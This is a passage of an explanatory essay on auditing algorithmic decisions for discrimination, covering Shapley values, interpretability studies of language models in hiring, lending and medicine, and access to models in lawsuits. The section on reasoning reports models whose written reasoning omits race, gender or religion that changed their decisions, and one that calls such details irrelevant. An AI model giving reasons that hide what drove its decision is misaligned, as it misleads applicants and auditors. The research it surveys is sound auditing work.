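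When a feature's importance is measured by how much the model's error rises after the feature's values are shuffled, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. For example, a lender might approve applicants with even house numbers and refuse the rest, even though house numbers have nothing to do with default. Shuffling the house numbers would replace one useless value with another, so the error would stay the same and the importance would be zero, although every decision depends on the house number. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on a feature should count how many decisions change after the shuffle, which in this example would be about half.

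*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) classifies permutation importance as a measure of predictive value and distinguishes it from several other things people may mean when they call a feature irrelevant. The lender's group label is certain to be irrelevant in only one of these senses.

| Sense of "irrelevant" | What it requires | Is the group label irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing the label never changes the forecast | Yes |
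| Statistical | Forecasts are distributed alike in both groups | No: they average 16.8% for members and 13.2% for others |
| Predictive | The best possible model does just as well without the label | No: its error would be 0.1250 with the label and 0.1266 without |
| Causal | Changing people's membership would not change their forecasts | It depends on the causal graph |

The label has no permutation importance because this particular model ignores it, even though a better model would use it.

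### Dividing up one applicant's score

Permutation importance describes a model's performance across many people, so it can't explain a single refusal. Shapley values can be calculated for one person. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In machine learning the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between one person's score and the average score. SHAP is the best-known software for calculating Shapley values.

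The calculation starts with the average score, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. The result depends on the order, so the calculation covers every order and takes the average. In the notation of Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the Shapley value of feature i is

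φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The values for all the features add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average.

Calculating v(S) is difficult because the model needs a value for every input, including the hidden features. Somebody has to decide how to fill those in. They can draw values from the whole population, regardless of what is already known about the applicant (marginal values), or only from people who share the applicant's known features (conditional values).

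Take a group member in postcode 1, whose score of 0.18 is 0.03 above average. If only her group is known, the marginal convention gives her a random applicant's postcode. Half of all applicants live in postcode 1, so her expected score is

0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.15.

The conditional convention gives her a random group member's postcode, and 80% of group members live in postcode 1:

0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.168.

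| What is known | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Postcode only | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Group only | 0.150 | 0.168 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.180 |

Postcode and the group label can be added in either order. Under the marginal convention, postcode adds 0.03 in both orders and the group label adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.03 and 0. Under the conditional convention, postcode adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.012 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.021. The group label adds 0.018 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.009.

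For the same model, an expert could thus tell a court either that group membership contributed nothing to this applicant's score or that it contributed almost a third of the gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says that how absent features are filled in is often the most consequential choice in this kind of analysis. The two conventions for filling them in are only guaranteed to agree when the features are independent of each other.

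### Which convention to use

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal values. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the software. In the world, group membership may affect address, or an earlier event may affect both. Inside the software, the only causal relation is that the inputs determine the output. Measuring the effect of one input means setting it to a value while leaving the others as they would otherwise be, which is what marginal values do.

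Their example is an extreme version of the lender's model. It has two features, each 0 or 1 and always equal to each other, and it outputs the first. Conditional values give the second feature 0.25 or −0.25, depending on the person, although the model never uses it. Janzing and colleagues point out that SHAP's inventors proposed conditional values in theory but approximated them with marginal ones because these were easier to compute. They think marginal values are the right choice in theory too. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and rejects conditional values whenever features are correlated, arguing that they mistake correlation for causation.

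Defenders of conditional values object that the marginal convention tests a model on people who could not exist. If a model uses age and years of work experience, filling in each one independently will produce some 20-year-olds with 30 years' experience. The model learned nothing about such people, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but those scores still affect the attributions.

Some people also see merit in giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. If the lender deletes the group label and its model recovers the same information from postcode, the label has a marginal value of zero, which hides what a critic is worried about, and a conditional value of 0.009, which draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health records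 from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index still received a substantial conditional value because it correlates with features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan. Conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease, who doesn't care which of two correlated genes the model uses. They tested the first claim on loans from the LendingClub website by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the features by marginal values than by conditional values. This result was almost inevitable,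 because in a linear model the marginal value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the amount that resetting the feature removes from the prediction.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about reliance. Conditional values can't distinguish a model that uses a proxy from one that uses the protected characteristic. If the lender's model used only the group label and ignored postcode, it would give the same applicant a score of 0.20, and her conditional values would be 0.035 for group and 0.015 for postcode. Both features get some credit under either model, although the law may treat the two models very differently. Neighbours whom the postcode model treats identically would also get different explanations. Someone in postcode 1 who is outside the group would have conditional values of −0.009 for group and 0.039 for postcode.

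An auditor who suspects a proxy can compare the average forecasts for the two groups, 16.8% and 13.2%. Chen and colleagues concede that such correlation checks are an alternative. The auditor can also calculate both kinds of Shapley value, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for models trained on US census data.

### What an attribution cannot predict

People often read attributions as advice. If income has a large attribution, an applicant may conclude that earning more would help, and if it has none, that income doesn't matter. This can be wrong. Suppose a model's forecast depends only on income, falling steadily from 25% for people who earn 20,000 to 5% for people who earn 60,000, with an average of 15%. Because income is the only feature, its attribution is the whole gap between a person's forecast and the average. Someone who earns 40,000 has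 a forecast of 15%, so the attribution for income is zero, but every extra 1,000 would lower the forecast by half a percentage point.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result. It covers every method that satisfies two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average.
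- **Linearity:** if a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own effect alone.

SHAP's Shapley values are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's score for an applicant and a baseline score, and linear, meaning the attributions for a sum of models are the sum of each model's attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that when a method has both properties and the model type is as flexible as a neural network, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant. Whatever number a feature receives, increasing that feature could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model. Someone who sees only the attribution, and has to be right about all such models, can do no better than guess which.

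The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. It also doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient, unless that distance is zero. But the experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods based only on small changes to a person's features sometimes did better on tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with different values of the feature.

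*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally accurate models use different correlated features. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and one model uses the first while another uses the second. A ranking that follows each model changes when the developer retrains, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to declare a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

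There is also no single best method to switch to. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on artificial data with 20 features, most of which had no effect on the outcome. Katakam, who works at the finance company Credit Karma, invented one of the five. Katakam's method did best on most measures, but LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, was better at picking out the most important features in one dataset, and SHAP was very slightly better in another. SHAP gave 16% to 50% of the total credit to features with no effect, and Katakam's method gave them 7% to 40%.

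Some of the credit given to useless features may have been deserved. Katakam's reference values came from the formula that generated the data, while the attributions described a neural network trained on that data. On two of the datasets, the network matched every training label, including the randomly wrong ones, so it had probably learned to use some of the useless features. Katakam also tested the methods on real records of income and credit card default, where nobody knows the correct attributions, by removing each method's top-ranked features and retraining the model. The five methods gave nearly the same results, and none was clearly best.

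All of these comparisons assume an honest developer. Sarpong and Commey note that people can manipulate a model so that its attributions look harmless while its predictions hardly change.

### The smallest sufficient set of features

Some computer scientists want to replace averages with logic. They look for a set of features that guarantees the decision, so that anyone with the same values for those features would get the same result, whatever their other features. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. A program can find one by starting with all the applicant's features and trying to drop them one at a time. For the refused applicant in postcode 1, the program can drop the group label, since everyone in postcode 1 is refused, but it can't drop postcode. Postcode alone is therefore the only minimal set that guarantees the refusal.

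Under this approach, a feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Shapley values can conflict with this definition, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features and four equally likely combinations of their values.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
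| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For a person with a 1 for both features, feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, and changing feature 2 would make no difference. The average output is 0.75. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Revealing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25. The two contributions of feature 1 cancel, so its Shapley value is 0, while feature 2 gets 0.25. Since the features are independent, marginal and conditional values are the same here, and switching between them would not change the result.

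*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measures how common such cases are. It checks every rule that turns four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision, except the two that always give the same answer, for a total of 65,534. The headline percentages count a rule if the problem occurs for any of its 16 possible inputs, so the share of inputs affected is lower.

| Problem | Share of rules | Share of cases |
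|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. A defender can reply that Shapley values compare a decision with the average and aren't meant to show what could have changed it. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, feature 2 matters a great deal for people with a 0 for feature 1, and the average includes those people. The non-zero values in the first row of the table are mistakes only if the reader takes them to mean that the feature could have changed this person's decision. A refused applicant is quite likely to read them that way.

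*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but connects it to the logical approach. To correct the scores, Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected score v(S) with 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't, so a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the refused applicant, postcode would get 1 and the group label 0. The average overlap between the corrected rankings and SHAP's ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements, where 1 is a perfect match, so Létoffé and colleagues overstate their results when they report essentially no correlation.

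With the logical approach, checking a guarantee can take a huge amount of computing. For complex models, researchers check it only against a sample of cases, so it holds only for that sample.

A sufficient set can also reveal a proxy in an individual decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example based on a well-known set of German credit records. The model rates an applicant called Yahya as a good risk, and the explanation consists of his age, savings, length of last credit, loan purpose and marital status. Sex is not among them. But Yahya is single and wants a car loan, and the records contain no single woman who wanted one. The explanation therefore fits only men, and Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination.

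Like the British requirement of exact correspondence, this test would miss the lender's postcode, which does not determine group membership with certainty. The result also depends on which facts the auditor treats as certain. Single women borrow money for cars, and if the records had included even one such woman, the test would have cleared the model of this charge.

### Reasons for refusing credit

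American lenders had to explain refusals long before SHAP existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

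The commentary allows several methods of choosing the reasons. A lender with a points system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. In a model that simply adds up points, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed. Or the lender may use the average of applicants who only just passed. The two methods can produce different letters, as in this invented case:

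| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Time at address | 10 | 18 | 25 |

Compared with all applicants, a rejected loan applicant is 10 points short on income and 8 on time at address, so income is the main reason for the rejection. Compared with applicants who just passed, the same person is 12 points short on income and 15 on time at address, so time at address is the main reason. A letter giving either reason would be acceptable, and the lender chooses which one to send.

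More complex models need an explanation tool to produce such a list. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested tools from seven companies, as well as open-source tools, on credit risk models. In results published in 2022, some tools reliably identified features that drove a model's refusals, but none performed best on every test. These results are more encouraging than the impossibility theorems, perhaps because real credit models are easier to explain than the worst case, and because naming the features that counted is easier than predicting what would happen if an applicant changed them.

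The duty to name factors that the lender actually scored is also a reason to use marginal values. A letter based on conditional values could list the refused applicant's group membership as a reason, although the lender's model doesn't use it. A letter based on marginal values would accurately list only her place of residence, but she would not learn from it what her postcode stands in for.

### Reading a zero and a non-zero value

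If an input has a non-zero marginal Shapley value and the calculation is exact, the model uses that input, meaning that changing it would change the output for at least one combination of the other inputs. But that combination may not occur in real life, and the value doesn't show whether the input affected the decision. The refused applicant's 0.03 for postcode was decisive because the lender's limit is 15%. With a limit of 20%, the attribution would be the same and she would have got the loan. A non-zero conditional value shows only that the model uses either the feature or something correlated with it.

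A marginal value of zero for one person shows only that the feature's contributions average to zero in that person's case. Zeros for everyone, as with the lender's group label, are much stronger evidence that the model ignores the feature. The decisions may still vary with group membership, because postcode can carry the same information.

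## What the inside of a language model can show

An auditor can test the invented lender's model by changing the postcode, because postcode has its own column. Suppose the lender instead gives each applicant's letter to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and asks it to approve or refuse the application. A letter has no columns, so nobody can list in advance everything the model might react to. The auditor can delete the applicant's name, but the letter may still mention a college, a hobby or a church.

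### Recovering a group from ordinary text

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can infer ethnicity and gender from anonymised CVs. They made 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then created 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They asked 18 models to identify each candidate's ethnicity and gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

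The languages were enough to reveal ethnicity. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.972 with all the additions, and its score hardly changed as the researchers removed the hobbies, volunteering and activities. It fell to 0.130 once they removed the languages too, close to the 0.10 it would have scored by giving the same answer for every CV.

Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real CVs probably reveal less. But the details also affected which CVs did well, and the models tended to favour those with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers had left out jobs that required a particular language, and they regard the markers as irrelevant to the work. An employer might reply that Mandarin is useful in many Singapore jobs even if the advert doesn't ask for it.

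Models can also infer the wrong group. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six leading models misjudging an author's age in examples where the writing style did not fit the stereotype. An applicant could therefore be treated worse because of a group they don't belong to.

### Present, in use, or merely usable

A language model splits text into short pieces and represents each piece as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in dozens of successive layers. These numbers are its activations. After the last layer it turns them into scores for possible next words, such as "yes" and "no". Researchers who have the model's files can read the activations and change them. Their experiments can support three different claims about race, or any other characteristic:

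- Information about race is present in the activations.
- That information affects the model's ordinary decisions.
- It could affect decisions if something amplified it.

The first claim resembles proxy capacity, and the second resembles proxy use. The third describes what happens under conditions that may never arise for any applicant.

| Tool | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
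|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict race from the activations | Information about race is present |
| Concept editing | Sets the race-related part of the activations to a neutral value | Ordinary decisions depended on it |
| Steering | Adds more of the race-related part | It could affect decisions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the activations into thousands of components and labels them | Some components go with race; removing or raising them tests the other claims |

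Successfully probing a model for a feature is weak evidence that the feature affects its decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests that many of the components a probe relies on do not cause the model's behaviour.

A feature can also affect a model's answer when a probe fails to find it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing certain activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

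Concept editing and steering both change the activations, and both often start from a difference between two averages. Researchers run the model on matched texts with Black-associated and White-associated names, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Call the result μ. If h stands for the activations at some point in the model, steering replaces them with

h′ = h + αμ,

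where α sets the strength. A value of 1 adds the average difference between the two sets of names.

Editing moves every text to the same position along the direction of μ. If u is that direction with its length set to 1, and b is the chosen position, then

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u.

Suppose texts with Black names average 6 along this direction and texts with White names average 2. The edit sets every text's value to the midpoint, 4. Pope and Sydnor's remedy for ordinary scoring models similarly treats everyone as having the average value of the protected characteristic.

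### An edit that closed a hiring gap

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real CVs from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and used four different wordings to tell the models not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the models recommended interviews at nearly the same rate across race and gender.

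They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With details about the technology company Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. In the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference to the commercial models.

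These comparisons prove that the names affected decisions, and they didn't require looking inside a model. The edit adds evidence about how the effect arises. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find directions for race and gender, then neutralised those directions in every layer of four open models (Mistral Small, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). All the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below 1.

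The edit was most informative when the CVs had no names. The models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those who belonged to one at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. An employer could say that the models were reacting to the colleges' reputations, and comparing decisions could not show whether that was true. But the edit, which Karvonen and Marks had built without using any colleges, removed most of this gap too. The models were therefore probably treating the college largely as a sign of race.

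The edit could also have removed something else correlated with race. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a protected characteristic can be entangled with content the task needs, and that removing too little of the characteristic gives a false sense of protection. General ability declined only slightly for most models. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

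A later study found gaps in the same direction in many more models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with each candidate's characteristics stated openly. Models further trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often, which an audit of race and sex alone would miss.

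Wang and colleagues compared ten of these models with their earlier versions. They found that the further training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. Inside three of the models, the training also shifted the contribution of disability less favourably than those of gender and race. However, the earlier versions hardly responded to anything, and the weight on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty therefore shrank relative to qualifications, although disabled candidates still lost more interviews than before.

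### Turning up one component

Editing requires researchers to know beforehand which characteristic they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to help them find influences they had not thought of. It approximates the model's activations as a sum of components from a list of thousands, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers, or another language model, then label each component by reading the texts that activate it. The labels can mislead. In hospital notes, a component labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to mentions of heart valve replacements.

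Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for components that predicted from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or white. The notes rarely mentioned race. In two sizes of Gemma-2, the best predictor responded to "African American" and also to words about cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

They then raised this "Black" component while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a component for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. This contrast makes it unlikely that merely disturbing the models caused the result.

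Ahsan and Wallace still amplified the component to get these figures. They chose the strength on 100 other summaries, using a formula that rewarded "yes" answers and fluent text. The increases are therefore closer to the component's maximum effect than to its effect on the answer for an ordinary patient.

For a more realistic test, they wrote the patient's race into medical cases and asked about diagnoses and pain relief. Changing the race shifted the models' answers in all five comparisons, though not always against Black patients. They then removed every component they had identified as racial, seven in one model and nine in the other. This changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. An auditor who ran only the second test might have concluded that race played no part, although the first test had shown that it did. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex cases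 the information about race is spread out and mixed with medical concepts.

### Fair decisions and a hidden difference

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a White-associated or a Black-associated name. Gemma-3 12B approved the two groups at nearly the same rate, 27.27% for White-associated names and 27.13% for Black-associated names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated one.

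The average difference in activations between the two sets of names grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann tested its importance by steering. They took 32 approved applications with White names and added multiples of the difference to their activations, pushing them towards those for Black names. In the middle layers, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. They conclude that the model has a "latent bias" that is relevant to decisions, and that testing outputs is not enough.

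The weak point is that the pushes were large. They ranged from 5 to 40 times the difference that a change of name normally makes. That difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so the pushes were roughly 5% to 40% of that size.

To see why this matters, suppose that applications pass by margins spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that the ordinary difference between names lowers the margin by 0.05.

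| Multiple of the natural difference | Fall in the margin | Approvals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 40 | 2.00 | 100% |

A push can therefore reverse every decision even if the ordinary effect is very small. Gemma approved about 409 of the White-name applications, and 2.5% of those is about 10. The actual imbalance was 2, but with 22 differing pairs, a true imbalance of up to about 11 could produce that result by chance. The mortgage data therefore don't establish an effect of this size, but they don't quite rule it out. The effect in a real model also need not be proportional to the size of the difference, and small differences may have no effect at all.

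Tripathy and Buckmann give two reasons to doubt that any strong push would have reversed the decisions. First, pushing approved applications with Black names towards the White average had little effect, though the push was just as strong. Second, pushing along the difference between two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names, reversed far fewer decisions. The second reason is weaker because those differences were much smaller, so the same multiples of them gave a weaker push.

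Results from other models make "bias" harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two sets of names equally, but steering it mostly reversed approvals for applicants with Black names. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers when steered at its sensitive layers. If the hidden difference were a stereotype about who repays, it would probably work in the same direction in both Gemma and Qwen.

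Tripathy and Buckmann also applied sparse autoencoders to four of Gemma's layers and found no component for race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many components, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 components each, were too small. The first explanation would fit Ahsan and Wallace's difficulty with realistic medical cases. In either case, an auditor who finds no race component cannot conclude that the model has no information about race.

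Other researchers have used checks that would strengthen the steering evidence. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a test that makes the push the same size as the change that natural inputs produce. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations with the variation across ordinary inputs and reports that its changes stayed within that range.

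Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closer to linking a hidden difference to a decision. They built a vector for expertise from sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding it raised the smaller Gemma-2 model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Demographic details also shifted the models' position along such vectors, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The shifts may have been too small to matter, or something else in the models may have offset them.

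If something is offsetting these hidden differences, it might stop working when the prompt changes. The models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt described an employer, which is a good reason to take hidden differences seriously. But they found the problem by testing decisions with more realistic prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann want regulators to consider making vendors prove that injecting a demographic difference does not systematically change outcomes. A model could fail that test without ever having treated an applicant worse, so a failure would be better used as a reason to test the model's decisions more widely.

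### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this chain of thought can omit features that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The reasoning never mentioned either. In the belligerence experiment, the models had to state the patient's race at the top of each answer, yet none of the explanations that followed referred to it.

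Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. They tested seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided on interviews, loans and university places. The search has four steps:

1. Another language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
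2. It rewrites applications in pairs, adding the factor to one version and removing it from the other.
3. A statistical test checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other.
4. A further model checks whether the reasoning gives the factor as a reason. If it does so in no more than 30% of the changed decisions, the factor counts as an unmentioned influence.

The influences the researchers found moved approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Those involving gender favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Some influences were not on the researchers' list of known biases. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and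 QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

Grok had fewer unmentioned influences, partly because its responses mentioned demographics more often. For one factor related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses mentioned the subject, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Its responses on loan decisions included statements that such details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts a denial like this as a mention and drops the factor, even if the factor changed the decision, in which case the denial would leave readers worse informed than no mention at all.

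The search can also miss factors that nobody proposes, and a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended factor. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, the method detected 85% of the cases. They use "bias" for any systematic influence and leave the user to judge whether it is improper. A lender might defend a preference for formal writing as a sign of care, while a regulator might suspect it is a proxy for education or national origin.

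Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make its decisions fairer. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, doing so removed the racial gap that details about Meta had caused, but the gap returned when they told the model to accept only the top 10%. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons widened the gaps in some models. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may show larger or smaller gaps.

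### Letting a person remove what is irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT, a method in which a person decides which components a model may use. To test it, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession predicted the right answer equally well, so the classifier could not learn from the data which one it was supposed to use.

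Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 components that contributed most to the answers of a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. They inspected the texts that activated each component and judged 55 of the components irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They switched off those 55, and in another version also retrained the classifier. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

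| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, which Marks and colleagues did not let SHIFT use.

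The test used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and an unusually clear division between relevant and irrelevant components. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a person can't inspect that part by looking at the components. Ahsan and Wallace tried a similar procedure on realistic medical cases and had little success.

Their "Black" component would also be hard to judge with SHIFT because it responds to both a patient's race and cocaine use, and a doctor may need to know about the cocaine use. Whoever inspects the component would have to remove both from the decision or keep both.

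## Getting access to the model in a lawsuit

An expert can't switch off parts of a language model, or even change a postcode and run a scoring model again, without access to the model. A refused applicant has only a letter giving a few reasons, while the company has the model, the other applicants' records and the engineers who built the system. An applicant who sues in the United States can try to get some of this through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over material the other asks for. The federal rules require the material to be relevant to the case and the burden of producing it to be proportionate to what the case needs.

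### Needing the model to ask for the model

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found a recurring Catch-22. Claimants must show that they need access before a company has to reveal how its system works, but they can't show this without already knowing something about the system. An applicant from postcode 1 may suspect that the invented lender's model uses her address, but the lender can reply that she has no evidence of this.

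Companies tend to resist disclosure with the same few arguments.

| What the company argues | The claimant's difficulty |
|---|---|
| A general description of the method is enough | Two systems built by the same method can behave differently |
| The developer's own studies show that the system works | The developer has an interest in the result, and may have tested it on other kinds of people |
| A person made the decision | The claimant doesn't know how closely that person followed the software |
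| The material is a trade secret | This objection applies however badly the claimant needs it |
| Disclosure would expose other people's data | Proving a disparity requires data about other people |
| Producing the material would cost too much | The company knows far more about the cost than the judge does |
| The material no longer exists | The company may have replaced the model or deleted its logs |

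Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and claimants usually lack: the model, the data, internal documents about the model's design, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools for running tests). They think people pay too little attention to the last three. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. The *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

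### Two rulings on the same source code

TrueAllele is a program that calculates how strongly DNA evidence points to a particular person. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court refused to give a defendant its source code. The judges reasoned that the defence's expert already understood the method and could read about it in patents and articles. They also relied on published studies of the program's accuracy. Most of these were by its developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

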